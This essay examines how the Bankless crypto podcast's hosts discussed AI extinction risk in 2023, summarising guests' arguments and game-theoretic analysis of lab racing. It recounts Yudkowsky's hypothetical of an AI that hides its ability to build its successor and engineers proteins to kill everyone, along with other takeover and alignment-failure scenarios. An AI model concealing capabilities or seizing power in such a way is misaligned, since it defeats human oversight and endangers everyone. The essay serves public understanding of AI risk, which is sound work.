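# How the Bankless Podcast's Hosts Treated AI Risk in 2023

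## The podcast, its hosts and the AI guests of 2023

Bankless is a podcast about cryptocurrency, which its makers bill as "The Ultimate Guide to Crypto Finance". Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman own and host it. Adams had founded a crypto investment firm, Mythos Capital, before starting Bankless as a newsletter in 2019. Hoffman came from RealT, a company that sells stakes in houses as blockchain tokens. The two launched the podcast in 2020. The name refers to a way of life the hosts recommend, in which people hold, lend and trade money through software that no bank or company controls.

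In February 2023 the hosts interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who told them that AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Over the next five months they asked an economist and several people who work on AI safety about the same risk. Neither host is an AI researcher. They came to the subject as investors and advocates for cryptocurrency.

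Until then the show had mostly covered crypto. A weekly news programme, the "rollup", covered token prices, funding rounds and the week's quarrels, while longer numbered interviews came out on Mondays. In September 2022 Bankless interviewed Zooko, a co-founder of the privacy currency Zcash, about government action against private payments. The year's last numbered episode made the case for buying into Ethereum, the blockchain the hosts favour, weeks after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. AI came up occasionally (the Zooko interview has a segment on AI and cryptography), but the hosts called the Yudkowsky interview their first episode on AI.

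AI never dominated the schedule afterwards either. Bankless released 20 episodes between 3 April and 10 May 2023, the busiest stretch of its run of AI episodes. Two of the 20 dealt with AI risk and one with business uses of AI in crypto. The others covered the podcast's usual subjects, with a good deal about failing banks and the US securities regulator.

### How an episode works

A numbered Bankless interview has several parts, and the hosts express their opinions more in some than in others. They record the introduction after the interview, so it includes their judgment of the conversation. The *Full Transcript* of the Yudkowsky episode opens with several minutes of introduction, in which Adams warns listeners away from the episode and criticises the hosts' own questioning. In the interview itself, Adams and Hoffman follow a written agenda and mostly ask questions, restate the answers and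 ask more questions. A question such as "why can't it be nice to us?" is poor evidence of what the host asking it believes.

The hosts record a debrief straight after the interview and sell it as part of a premium subscription. Adams promised subscribers "our raw and unfiltered thoughts on the episode". The Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano interviews each had a debrief. The hosts' frankest remarks therefore went to a smaller and more committed audience than the interviews did.

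Some episodes also had a collectible. For the Yudkowsky interview, Bankless (2023) issued 100 tokens on Ethereum, with artwork generated from about 20 seconds of the conversation in which Yudkowsky says that the first powerful AI will be evil because nobody knows how to make a good one. Ten percent of the proceeds were to go to MIRI. It was normal for the show to combine frightening subjects with merchandise, and it also ran its usual advertisements for exchanges and wallets alongside discussion of the end of the world.

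### The episodes in order

Dates for these interviews vary between listings because Bankless posted most of them on its website some days before they reached the public feed.

| On the website | Public feed | Number | Title and guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | 20 February 2023 | 159 | *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* |
| – | Shortly afterwards, live | – | Follow-up questions to Yudkowsky on Twitter Spaces |
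| 15 April | 17 April | 167 | *Eliezer is Wrong. We're NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson* |
| 22 April | 24 April | 168 | *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* |
| 23 June | 26 June | 177 | *AI is a Ticking Time Bomb with Connor Leahy* |
| 6 July | 20 July | Zuzalu #3 | *Revolutionizing AI: Tackling the Alignment Problem*, with Nate Soares and Deger Turan |

Yudkowsky helped choose the second and third guests. According to the *Full Transcript*, when Adams asked whom the show should consult next, Yudkowsky named Christiano and Hanson. Both had been arguing with him for years.

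The show also routinely followed an alarming guest with a dissenter. In March 2023, between the Yudkowsky and Hanson interviews, Bankless (2023) aired the investor Balaji Srinivasan's prediction that the dollar would collapse within 90 days and asked listeners who should come on to counter it. Four days later, it released an interview with Ben Hunt, who argued that the banks were solvent. The AI interviews followed the same pattern over a longer period, so the title of the Hanson episode presents the other side of a debate and not necessarily the hosts' own conclusion.

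Hoffman interviewed Leahy without Adams. The Soares episode is part of a series from Zuzalu, a two-month gathering that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin started in Montenegro that spring.

Buterin is the most surprising absence from this list. He was a regular on the show, which released a two-part interview with him, *What's Next?*, in 2022. In the February introduction, Adams suggested an episode with both Buterin and Yudkowsky, but admitted that nobody had yet asked Buterin. No such episode appears in the feed that spring or autumn. Buterin appeared in September 2023, in a recording from a crypto conference, but the episode covered Ethereum's uses and the next bull market.

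Bankless gave AI risk little coverage after July. The feed from 27 September to 17 November, as listed by Bankless (2023), has no interview on the subject. On 20 November, Bankless (2023) released two related episodes. In number 197, the economist Samuel Hammond discussed how AI and crypto might restructure the state, and a shorter news episode covered OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman. The next guest to focus on AI risk was Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos. In February 2024 he appeared in Bankless' *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (2024) to argue that the people predicting doom were wrong and that progress should speed up.

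### The terms the hosts and guests used

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could get a powerful AI to copy a strawberry, cell for cell, without destroying the world as a side effect. This concern was more basic than whose morals to program into an AI, which is roughly what Hoffman at first thought alignment was about.

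A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms all of humanity at every mental task. Yudkowsky explained it to the hosts through markets, which they knew well. An ordinary investor cannot reliably beat the market's price for Microsoft stock, because whatever they know is already in the price. A chess engine has the same advantage over a human player in choosing moves. A superintelligence would have that advantage over everyone in everything, so anyone who thought they had found a better way for it to reach its goals would be mistaken.

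Foom is a very fast, self-driven rise of one AI system to superintelligence. In this scenario, an AI that is better than people at building AI builds a better one, which is better still at building AI, and so on. Since 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky had been disputing how fast this loop would run and whether a single system could get far ahead of all the others before anyone reacted.

In a Moloch trap, each party's incentives lead all of them to an outcome none wants. Hoffman brought the idea into the follow-up session. According to the *Transcript*, he described Moloch as coordination failure and applied it to AI laboratories. If all the laboratories agree to go carefully, the reward for the one that breaks the agreement grows.

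### What the guests argued

Yudkowsky put ChatGPT's chance of taking over the world at zero. His argument was about later systems, and it started from how engineers build AI. They adjust a huge array of numbers, step by step, until the outputs score well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what goals the system ends up with. His one worked example of such a process was evolution. Natural selection optimised humans only for spreading their genes, yet people had no notion of genes until scientists discovered them, and they use condoms. The drives that selection gave us led to children in the old environment but no longer reliably do so in the new one. Yudkowsky expected AI, likewise, to behave well in training but differently outside it. He argued that a powerful system with its own goals would not need to hate human beings to harm them, since they "are made of atoms that it can use for something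 else".

He was then asked whether such an AI might spare people out of a little leftover concern. He answered that a little would be enough, but that giving an AI a little concern for people is as hard as giving it full concern.

The other half of Yudkowsky's case is about retries. Researchers in most fields begin too hopeful, fail, and learn why the problem is hard. Yudkowsky told the hosts that people could solve alignment this way with 50 years and unlimited attempts, but that the first serious failure would kill everyone. In the scenario he sketched, a laboratory's AI becomes able to write its own successor, hides this ability, and pays somebody to mix mail-ordered proteins. This gives it microscopic machines that kill everyone in the same second. He offered the scenario as a lower bound, because a superintelligence could think of at least what he could. Errors in its details would therefore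 do little damage to the argument, which depends on two claims, that goals slip out of control in training and that the jump in ability comes too fast for a second try.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, objected that the story of a sudden jump in AI ability combines many unlikely assumptions. One AI system must find a way to improve itself enormously, though past improvements in technology have mostly been small. The improvement must work across a broad range of tasks and continue for a long time. The owners, who have every reason to watch a valuable product, must fail to notice. The system must turn from a tool into an agent that acts for itself, and its goals must then change radically, from serving customers to something that requires their deaths. If these six steps were independent and each had even odds, the chance of all six happening would be below 2 percent.

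The steps are not quite independent, though. Yudkowsky's AI conceals itself because it is clever, so granting him the first step makes the fourth much more likely. He also doesn't think the goals need to change, because he believes they never matched in the first place and good behaviour in training merely hid the gap. Hanson's reply to foom is stronger than his reply to this argument about goals. Bankless' *We're Not Going to Die* (2023), the show's page for the interview, includes two of Hanson's other claims, that a war among many AIs is more likely than the rule of one and that regulation of AI is a greater threat than AI.

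Paul Christiano's views fell between theirs. He ran the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and had led the team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models. Yudkowsky credited him with inventing the key idea behind ChatGPT, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. In Bankless' *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023), the hosts set out to ask how big the problem is, how hard it is, and how solvable. Christiano treated it as a serious technical problem that people can work on. He told them he saw something like a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die, and perhaps even odds of catastrophe once AI systems reach human level.

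Those numbers are terrible by any ordinary standard and sounded reassuring only next to Yudkowsky's. The two men's estimates differ largely because Christiano expected AI to advance more gradually, which would let researchers test their methods on weaker systems whose failures people would survive. He discussed several of these methods with the hosts, including scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people check work too difficult for them to judge unaided, training models to be honest, and looking inside neural networks to see how they reach their answers.

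Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, brought the show back to warnings about AI. He focused on the race between laboratories, whose leaders he thought were driven more by ideology than by money. The main points of Bankless' *AI is a Ticking Time Bomb with Connor Leahy* (2023) include his view that government regulation is the easiest and most effective way to buy time, which is nearly the opposite of Hanson's view. The same week, Leahy also appeared on another podcast, in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023).

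Nate Soares was Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI and shared his pessimism about the dangers of superintelligence and the shortage of people with the talent to work on the problem. Bankless' *Revolutionizing AI* (2023) paired him with Deger Turan of the AI Objectives Institute, who held that people must learn to align with one another before they can align AI, and that AI could help them do it.

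## What the hosts said about the danger, episode by episode

Adams came close to saying that Yudkowsky frightened the hosts in February and the next guests calmed them down in April. That account fits some of what Adams said, but it doesn't fit Hoffman well, because Hoffman made his most alarmed statement a few days after the interview with Hanson, one of the guests who supposedly calmed them.

### February: Adams is shaken and Hoffman shrugs

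Neither host went into the Yudkowsky interview talking about AI as a threat to his own life. Adams had been playing with ChatGPT and found it friendly and useful. He told Yudkowsky that it had written him a sweet poem. Hoffman said crypto people were mostly futurists who already expected to share the world with sentient AIs in their lifetimes.

By the time the hosts recorded the introduction, Adams was "leaving this episode shaken", according to the *Full Transcript*. He wanted to refute some of Yudkowsky's claims but admitted, "I don't even know enough to fully disagree with anything he's saying." He compared himself to a patient who appreciates a doctor's honesty about a terminal illness.

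Adams never said he believed AI would kill everyone. When he asked Yudkowsky how long people had left, he added "if you turn out to be correct", and he then asked which other doctors to consult for a second opinion. In the question session after the episode, he said he had reacted as he did because he had not heard the full argument before, Yudkowsky was sincere, and he could see these things on the horizon himself. The first two reasons would have been true even if Yudkowsky had been wrong. Still, Adams took the warning seriously enough to act on it a little. The hosts end each episode by giving listeners something to do, and this time he sent them to look at MIRI's work.

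Hoffman described himself in the introduction as someone who hears this kind of thing, thinks "Oh, whatever, okay" and goes about his life. He was describing his temperament, and he offered no reason to think Yudkowsky was mistaken. He also explained there that he and Adams had abandoned their agenda because "nothing else really matters". Near the end of the interview, Adams said he was almost at a loss for words, and Hoffman replied, "I've had nothing for a while now." Hoffman had no better answer to Yudkowsky than Adams did, but he seemed less upset and was surprised at how hard the conversation had hit his co-host. In the debrief, Adams asked for some counselling, and Hoffman promised to put his "psych hat on".

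Bankless released that debrief to everyone the day after the episode, an exception to its usual practice. Bankless' *DEBRIEF* (2023) runs for 31 minutes, and its description includes the line "The fate of humanity might depend on it." The line is poor evidence of what either host thought, since the description also advertises the premium subscription. Adams later told Yudkowsky that he and Hoffman had wondered, while debriefing, why an AI wouldn't simply blast off from Earth and leave people alone. They had immediately begun to question whether an AI with strange goals would lead to human extinction.

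In the question session, Hoffman said he doubted that an AI on the internet could do much in the physical world with today's robotics. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence would invent whatever technology it lacked. Hoffman then objected that a large part of the argument rested on intelligence exploding very quickly. After a few more exchanges, he stopped himself and said he could keep trying other lines of logic but would start to feel he was "in the bargaining phase of death".

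Hoffman still tried one more objection, betting that human ingenuity would come up with a solution nobody can see yet. The remark about bargaining was partly a joke, but it suggests he had noticed that he was looking for objections because he wanted one of them to work. That is hard to reconcile with "Oh, whatever, okay". He also repeated a listener's theory that the episode had affected Adams more because Adams had children and Hoffman did not.

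### April: looking for a second opinion

In February, Adams opened the show by welcoming listeners to "the frontier of internet money and internet finance". Introducing the Hanson episode, he added "and also AI", then promised as usual to show them how to "front run the opportunity".

Adams told listeners that the Yudkowsky interview had left him with "existential dread" and that he had struggled to process it. He told Hanson that Hoffman had tried to talk to him afterwards ("Ryan, it's okay"), but that they both knew they had to find somebody with "another interpretation." This is the best evidence for the story of fear followed by reassurance, because Adams said he was looking for a less frightening account.

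However, Adams remembered the February interview as bleaker than it was. He told Hanson that Yudkowsky had advised people to spend time with their loved ones, and insisted that he was not being hyperbolic. The *Full Transcript* contains no such advice, either in the interview or in the question session. According to Adams, Yudkowsky also said that humanity "didn't have a chance". Yudkowsky was extremely pessimistic, but he also said that he wouldn't keep fighting if he had "literally zero hope".

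Adams added that Hoffman had gone through an existential crisis too. Hoffman put it more mildly to Hanson, saying that he, Adams and many listeners had "felt trouble with" a line of reasoning that was so easy to follow and led to the brink of disaster.

The published transcript of Bankless' interview with Hanson does not separate or name the speakers. Readers can be certain which host made a remark only where he mentions the other or otherwise reveals who he is, and several of the most interesting remarks have no such clue.

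One host told Hanson, "for me personally, I'm more of a techno optimist", meaning someone who thinks that technological progress is good on the whole and should rarely be held back. Hanson had just asked what would happen if a million years' worth of change in human culture and values arrived in a hundred years. The host said he would be inclined to embrace such change, "within reason", but immediately added that Yudkowsky had described a different prospect, the "actual obliteration of humanity". His optimism was about change, so the remark does not show how likely he thought extinction was.

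A host came closer to real disbelief when he reviewed the assumptions Hanson had listed. He found some harder to believe than others and singled out the last one, that the AI's goals change and it destroys humanity. He "didn't understand" why Yudkowsky thought this would happen. Yudkowsky had given a reason in February, when Adams asked him about an AI leaving Earth. He said that an AI that used up the planet's readily available energy on its way out could begin colonising the universe slightly earlier. The host neither mentioned this answer nor explained what was wrong with it, so he was expressing puzzlement more than rebutting the argument. He sounds like Adams, who had asked several versions of the same question in February, but this resemblance isn't enough to identify him.

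At other moments the hosts argued that AI was more dangerous than Hanson thought. Hanson believed that each generation drifts away from the values of the one before, and that AI descendants would continue this pattern. A host objected that children at least start from their parents. He said an AI has "no trail of evolutionary history" to give it values, so it would be "completely rogue" from its creation. He called the missing part the "bootloader for values and alignment", after the small program that starts a computer.

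Hanson answered that companies would make AIs like people because they would design them to fill jobs that people had done. One of the hosts, still not satisfied, suggested that Hanson was assuming AIs would absorb human values by osmosis from the engineers who built them. This was probably Hoffman, since the objection comes directly after a joke addressed to "Ryan". If so, he was now challenging a hope similar to one he had raised with Yudkowsky in February on behalf of listeners, that an AI trained on human writing would absorb human values from it.

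Later, in an interview that Bankless titled *We're NOT Going to Die*, Hanson said that humans against robots was only one of many ways future societies might divide, and that a conflict could just as well have people and AIs on both sides. A host replied that people "tend to be pretty racist" and would easily forget their own quarrels once a new species was competing with them for resources. The host thought some conflict between humans and robots was possible, and said he might even call it likely.

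Hanson offered little reassurance anyway. When a host asked whether economics was the reason the robots wouldn't kill us, Hanson said that if they did, they would do it in "the usual economic way". They also discussed horses, which cars had put out of work and which now mostly live as pets. One host, presumably Adams because he is the one with children, said he wasn't sure he was ready to be a pet, but "that's a problem for my kids probably. Hopefully."

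### The pause letter and the elites

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. One of the hosts first described the proposal to Hanson as a pause on "all general AI experiments", then gave the actual terms and asked whether Hanson would sign.

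Hanson would not sign the letter calling for a six-month pause. He said that researchers would learn little in that time and that the real purpose must be to let governments make the pause permanent, as he thought they had more or less done with nuclear power. A host asked whether the danger would be worth "pulling the fire alarm over" if a worldwide pause could be enforced, and Hanson still said no. Neither host said whether he would have signed the letter himself.

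Hoffman then summarized the discussion so far at length. The speaker is certainly Hoffman this time, because he refers to "the future tech optimist that Ryan and I are". He said AI, crypto, longevity research and synthetic biology were all innovations that a contented social elite would prefer to contain, using its "large centralized power" to keep the world under control.

Most of this restated Hanson's argument, and Hoffman finished by asking Hanson if it was a good summary. But the label of optimist was Hoffman's own, and he applied it to both himself and Adams. A listener who stopped here could reasonably have concluded that the hosts now saw calls to slow AI down as one more attempt to hold back the future.

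### Hoffman sounds the alarm

Within days, Hoffman cited the pause letter as a reason for alarm in a newsletter promoting the interview with Christiano, which Bankless opened to paying subscribers on 22 April. In *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, he told readers that Bankless did not "pull the fire-alarm" unless something was "truly mission-critical". He wrote that the alignment problem met that standard, so "we're sounding the alarm", and added, "This is not a drill."

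As his main evidence, Hoffman wrote that Christiano had given a 10–20 percent chance of misaligned AI leading to a catastrophic outcome for the human race. Hoffman conceded that those odds were "low(ish)" but wrote that there was a lot to lose.

That was Christiano's figure for a deadly AI takeover only. Hoffman left out Christiano's higher figure, up to 50-50, for doom overall. Bove (2023) quoted both figures in the Fortune article *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*. Hoffman's phrase, "a catastrophic outcome for the human race", better describes what the higher figure covers.

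Christiano's written estimates show a similar gap. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a set of charts based on them, gives a 22 percent chance of AI takeover and a 46 percent chance that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The second figure includes disasters in which no AI seizes control. Hoffman almost certainly noticed the subject during the interview, because Bankless' own list of segments has "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI" straight after the introduction.

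Hoffman also misdescribed the pause letter, writing that Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, had called for a six-month pause on "all AI development". The proposed pause covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, a limit that a host had read out on Hoffman's own show the week before. As Bove noted, the letter's signatories wanted more research on making existing systems reliable.

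Haste explains these mistakes better than salesmanship or a plan to frighten people does, because not all of them exaggerate the danger. The wrong description of the letter makes expert opinion sound more alarmed than it was, but leaving out the 50-50 figure makes Christiano sound considerably less alarmed. Hoffman also toned down Yudkowsky's prediction that everybody would die, turning it into a warning about a virus that "escapes the lab and takes over the internet".

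The newsletter was still an advertisement, and its one listed action step was to become a paying subscriber and watch the interview. For the collectible edition of the same interview, Bankless used the opposite pitch: "We're on a mission to calm our fears on AI." The artwork came from the moment when Christiano explains the most likely way for AI to kill us. The tone of either pitch deserves little weight, because the show sold the same conversation as both alarming and calming.

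Hoffman argued that a 10 or 20 percent chance of extinction is intolerable, a position someone can hold while thinking Yudkowsky badly wrong. It may also explain why he shrugged at near-certain extinction in February but urged readers to "make it a big deal" in April over much lower odds. In February he had called Yudkowsky's subject "a topic of despair", which left people little to do, whereas Christiano offered a problem they might solve. This is a guess about Hoffman's motives, but it fits his words better than the idea that each new guest made him calmer.

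Adams's view is harder to determine by this point. Hoffman wrote "we" throughout, as he had when he called them both optimists, but only his name was on the newsletter. An unsigned note from the Bankless team above it called the conversation "pretty mind-blowing" and said that AI would "touch everything", but neither remark gives a view of the risk.

### June to November: back to the pessimists

Judging by their next choices of guest, the April interviews do not seem to have settled the matter for the hosts. In June, Hoffman interviewed Leahy in *AI is a Ticking Time Bomb*. The title is again the guest's view, but booking Leahy suggests that Hoffman thought the pessimists still had something to tell his audience, although the show may have returned to the subject simply because people listened the last time.

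The July episode from Zuzalu, with Soares and Turan, was gloomier than its title, *Revolutionizing AI*. Participants at Zuzalu had been discussing several overlaps between AI and crypto, such as AI agents that operate on Ethereum, but Bankless called alignment the "focal point" and described the views on it as "pessimistic and resigned optimistic".

The show hardly covered AI risk between then and late November, but that is poor evidence that the hosts had stopped worrying. They had spent most of their time on crypto even in the weeks when Hoffman was telling readers that this was not a drill.

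## How the hosts connected AI risk to crypto

Late in the Yudkowsky interview, Adams said the hosts had saved the last part for crypto, the metaverse and AI, but that discussing them now felt pointless. He still mentioned one of the questions, which was whether people in crypto should worry that they were building property rights and programmable money (money that software can hold and send under rules written in code) for AIs "to sort of use against us".

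Adams then answered for Yudkowsky, guessing that he would say "yeah, absolutely" and add that it made no difference, because the end would be the same whatever anyone did with crypto. Adams immediately asked what a worried listener should do, and Yudkowsky answered that question instead.

The question was better than Adams thought. In Yudkowsky's own scenario, the AI has to pay somebody to mix the proteins that arrive in the mail. An AI can't walk into a bank and open an account, but it could create a crypto wallet without anyone's permission. If Yudkowsky was right about superintelligence, Adams was right to drop the question, since an AI that clever would find some other way to pay. But people could still stop a weaker AI, and cutting off its money might be one of the easier ways to do it. The question suited Hanson and Christiano better, because both expected AI to advance more gradually.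 However, the Hanson interview left about two minutes for crypto, and Bankless lists no segment on it for the Christiano interview.

Crypto also came up with Yudkowsky in other ways. He thanked the crypto community for its donations ("You really made a difference") but advised people who had grown rich from crypto not to start their own research groups. He also suggested that people who break cryptographic systems might try breaking AI systems, since that was how anyone learned whether a system was secure. Adams said that people in crypto cared about coordination problems throughout society. The hosts pursued the connection to coordination much further than the others.

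### Coordination and the Moloch trap

Adams was the first to ask why everyone building AI couldn't "just all agree to be very, very careful." He said this was one of several questions the 10-year-old in him wanted to ask, and pointed out that countries had had nuclear weapons since the 1940s and had not destroyed the world.

Yudkowsky thought AI was much harder to control. In *Full Transcript*, he asks the hosts to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear weapon by piling up laundry detergent. The pile produces gold as it grows, until it gets too large and ignites the atmosphere, and nobody can calculate the size at which that happens. Politicians might agree to enforce a limit if every scientist calculated the same one, but without a known limit, each owner of a pile has a good reason to add a little more. Soon afterwards, Adams summed up the conversation as "a giant Moloch trap".

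The name comes from *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who took it from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. In one of Alexander's examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake and all run filters to keep it clean. Any one farm can save money by switching off its filter, and it suffers only a small share of the extra pollution. One after another, the farms switch off their filters until everyone is poorer. Alexander thought only something more powerful than all the competitors could end such contests for good, and his candidate was a superintelligence that shared human values.

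Hoffman's claim in the question session was more specific. The more people "coordinate and stay in agreement with each other", he said, the larger the incentive for somebody to "fork off" and go faster. (In crypto, a fork happens when a group copies shared code and runs its own version.)

A game with two labs shows how this works. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each cell is Lab A's.

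| | Lab B goes slowly | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A goes slowly** | 6, 6 | 1, 10 |
| **Lab A races** | 10, 1 | 3, 3 |

If Lab B goes slowly, Lab A gets 6 by going slowly too and 10 by racing, a gain of 4. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 1 by going slowly and 3 by racing, a gain of 2. Lab A does better by racing in either case. Lab B can reason the same way, so both race and get 3 each when they could have had 6. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Hoffman adds that a lab gains more by breaking the agreement when its rival keeps it (4) than when its rival breaks it too (2).

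That addition depends on the numbers. If falling behind is ruinous, a slow lab with a racing rival might get −5 instead of 1. A lab whose rival races then gains 8 by racing too, and an agreement that the rival keeps halves that gain. Both labs still race, but mainly out of fear of falling behind. Yudkowsky's description of the companies sounds closer to this version. He told Hoffman that they were storming ahead because Microsoft didn't want to lose to Google and Google didn't want to lose to Microsoft.

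Enforcement would change the result in the table. If an inspector caught every lab that raced and fined it 5, racing against a slow rival would yield 5, less than the 6 for going slowly, and racing against a racer would yield −2, less than the 1 for going slowly. Both labs would then go slowly. If the inspector caught only half of the labs that raced, the fine would have to be more than 8 to have the same effect.

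The labs would also go slowly if both believed that racing was likely enough to kill everyone. Suppose everyone's death counts as −100 and going slowly is safe. If a lab thinks racing would kill everyone with probability *p*, racing against a slow rival is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. That falls below 6 once *p* is above about 4 percent, so a fairly modest fear is enough, at least with these numbers. But both labs have to share it. A lab that puts the risk at 1 percent expects 8.9 from racing, so it races. Its cautious rival may then decide to race too, since the danger exists either way.

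Yudkowsky had already told the hosts why he expected neither remedy. A worldwide ban would have to cover North Korea and any dictator who only wanted the gold. He asked how the United States and China could ever agree to use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster of AI chips. He didn't expect a shared belief either, saying that the heads of the major labs seemed "openly contemptuous" of the issue. Friends had told him that researchers at OpenAI were very worried in private but could not say so publicly. Private worry does little to change the game, because a rival who can't see it has no reason to slow down.

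In April, Hoffman was more hopeful about coordination. In the newsletter that cited Christiano's risk estimate and the pause letter, he called alignment "perhaps the largest moloch-trap" that humanity would have to navigate in our lifetimes. He wrote that this was why Bankless had talked about coordination and Moloch from the start, and that "this is what we've been training for." He asked readers to spread the word and educate people.

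This was an attempt to create the shared belief, probably the only one of the two remedies a podcast can help with. But the people who most needed to hold it were a few laboratory leaders, and most of Hoffman's readers came for crypto. Adams had asked Yudkowsky in February whether educating the world was useful. Yudkowsky thought that perhaps a tenth of people could come to understand the danger, and asked, "But then what do they do?"

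Hoffman also wrote, "It's all coordination, all the way down." Yudkowsky had rejected that view two months earlier. He said that anyone hoping for a political solution had "frankly not understood the technical problem", because they imagined that they just had to stop some bad actor. His objection applies to the 6s in the table, which are right only if labs that go slowly will eventually build something safe. If nobody knows how to do that, an agreement only postpones the disaster, and even the most careful lab can cause it. When Hoffman suggested that companies weren't doing even 1 percent of what they needed to, Yudkowsky answered that spending ten times as much wouldn't get them to 10 percent, because they didn't know what to spend it on.

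This is a good objection to Hoffman's slogan, but it doesn't make coordination useless. Yudkowsky also believed that people could solve alignment if they had 50 years and unlimited attempts. An agreement to go slowly could provide some of that time, but not the unlimited attempts.

### Good AIs, bad AIs and open source

In another question from his 10-year-old self, Adams asked why, if somebody made a bad AI, people shouldn't create "a whole bunch of good AIs" to fight it.

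This is roughly how a blockchain protects itself. Nobody has to trust any single computer on the Ethereum network, because the network stays secure as long as enough of its computers follow the rules. Yudkowsky replied that there would be no good AIs to begin with, because nobody knew how to make even one.

The hosts also asked about open source, the practice of publishing a program's code so that anyone can inspect, copy or change it. Crypto depends on open source because people who refuse to trust a bank need to be able to check the software that replaces it. Yudkowsky had attacked OpenAI's founding idea of sharing powerful AI widely, describing it as putting "a demon summoning circle in every household". In the question session, Adams asked whether OpenAI had started as a completely open-source project. Yudkowsky called that "the original suicidal vision" and said the company's later commercial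 turn was an improvement, but not a big enough one.

Hoffman suggested that people could develop AI responsibly after all, and that the knowledge had to stay private because open sharing was "really the path towards doom". He began another sentence, "Like, normally knowledge...", but Yudkowsky cut him off with "No, no, no, no." Hoffman was probably about to say that keeping the knowledge private went against his usual belief in openness. Yudkowsky told him that open source was merely a "less dignified path straight off the edge", and that keeping everything closed and in the right hands "will also kill you".

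He argued against publishing mainly because he expected that any safe way of running a powerful AI would involve deliberately restricting how much thinking it did, and anyone with a copy could remove the restrictions. This argument is hard to answer if one unrestricted copy is enough to end the world, but much weaker if other AIs could contain it. So the dispute about open source depends on Adams's question of whether AIs could check one another.

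### Hanson's case for many AIs

Hanson gave the hosts a better version of Adams's idea, because it didn't require any good AIs. He asked them to imagine a world full of AIs that improve themselves while their values drift apart. People in this world can no longer compete for work, so they retire and live on their savings, which raises the question of what stops the AIs from taking those savings.

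Hanson compared humans living among powerful AIs to today's retirees. Younger people could physically kill all the retirees and take their property, he said, but they depend on the same laws to protect them from each other. If they robbed the retirees, everyone would wonder who was next. He argued that AIs with conflicting interests would likewise need law and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and robbing humans would put that peace at risk. Hanson thought the main danger in Yudkowsky's scenario was that the AI was alone, more than that its goals were strange, because a single AI stronger than everyone else would have no rivals it needed to keep the peace with.

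Hanson called his scenario "more decentralized", and one of the hosts concluded that "we should really hope for a pluralistic world of many AIs". When Hanson complained that Yudkowsky assumed an AI without internal divisions, a host put this in crypto terms: "There's no code forking."

Hanson admitted that his scenario could fail. The AIs might revolt and seize human property, as people have done to each other, or they might displace people peacefully, as cars displaced horses. Property rights offer little protection against displacement, because AIs could legally outbid people for land and energy until people's savings ran out.

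The comparison with retirees has a weakness that Hanson didn't mention. Workers have a special reason to protect retirees because they expect to retire themselves, but no AI expects to become human. AIs could keep strict property law among themselves and exclude people from it, much as colonial settlers often respected one another's titles to land taken from others. Hanson's best reply is that alliances shift, so some AIs might side with some people against other AIs. That seems plausible while people still have something to offer an ally, but less so afterwards. The argument also requires that no AI gets far ahead of the rest, which Yudkowsky did not accept.

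Hanson's argument nearly reversed the question Adams had dropped in February. Adams had worried that AIs would use a property system against people, whereas Hanson thought that sharing one with AIs might keep people alive. With the interview almost over, one of the hosts asked for his "hot takes on crypto" and added, "check that box," but they did not ask whether crypto might be that shared system. Hanson said he had no new take. His old one was that crypto rewarded people for white papers and algorithms but lacked people to adapt the technology to customers' needs. The segment runs from 1:40:00 to 1:42:20 in Bankless's chapter list.

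### Whether the hosts saw the conflict

The hosts' two themes conflict. A binding agreement to develop AI slowly needs somebody who can inspect data centres everywhere and punish anyone who breaks the limits, including governments that never signed. Few people want that much power in one place, and advocates of decentralization want it less than most.

In April, Hoffman introduced the Hanson episode by listing the subjects that connected it to the rest of the show, including "competition versus coercion" and Moloch. By the first he meant that competition is better than control, but Moloch is a name for the harm that uncontrolled competition causes. During the interview he complained about elites and their centralized power. In the newsletter days later, he wanted everyone "to coordinate around" the danger from AI, but he didn't say who would enforce the result or mention his earlier complaint.

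In February the hosts had used the Moloch argument to explain why racing was a trap, but one of them later used it against restraint. He told Hanson that if most tribes choose peace, a single expansionist tribe can conquer them all, so anyone who declines to expand is choosing to be conquered. He applied this to the pause letter, which he treated as a sign of which kind of civilization humanity wanted to be. Hanson, who opposed the pause himself, objected that by that logic everyone should steal, since somebody else will if they don't, but people make laws and catch thieves. He thought the logic did hold in space, where nobody enforces laws.

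Crypto offers a possible way to reconcile the themes. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and pays out money under fixed rules, can enforce some promises without a central authority. In the game above, each lab could deposit 5 and lose it for racing, which has the same effect as the fine. But the contract can't detect what happens inside a data centre, so somebody has to report whether a lab has cheated, and whoever does so holds much of the power that the contract was supposed to eliminate. The contract also can't penalise a lab that never pays the deposit.

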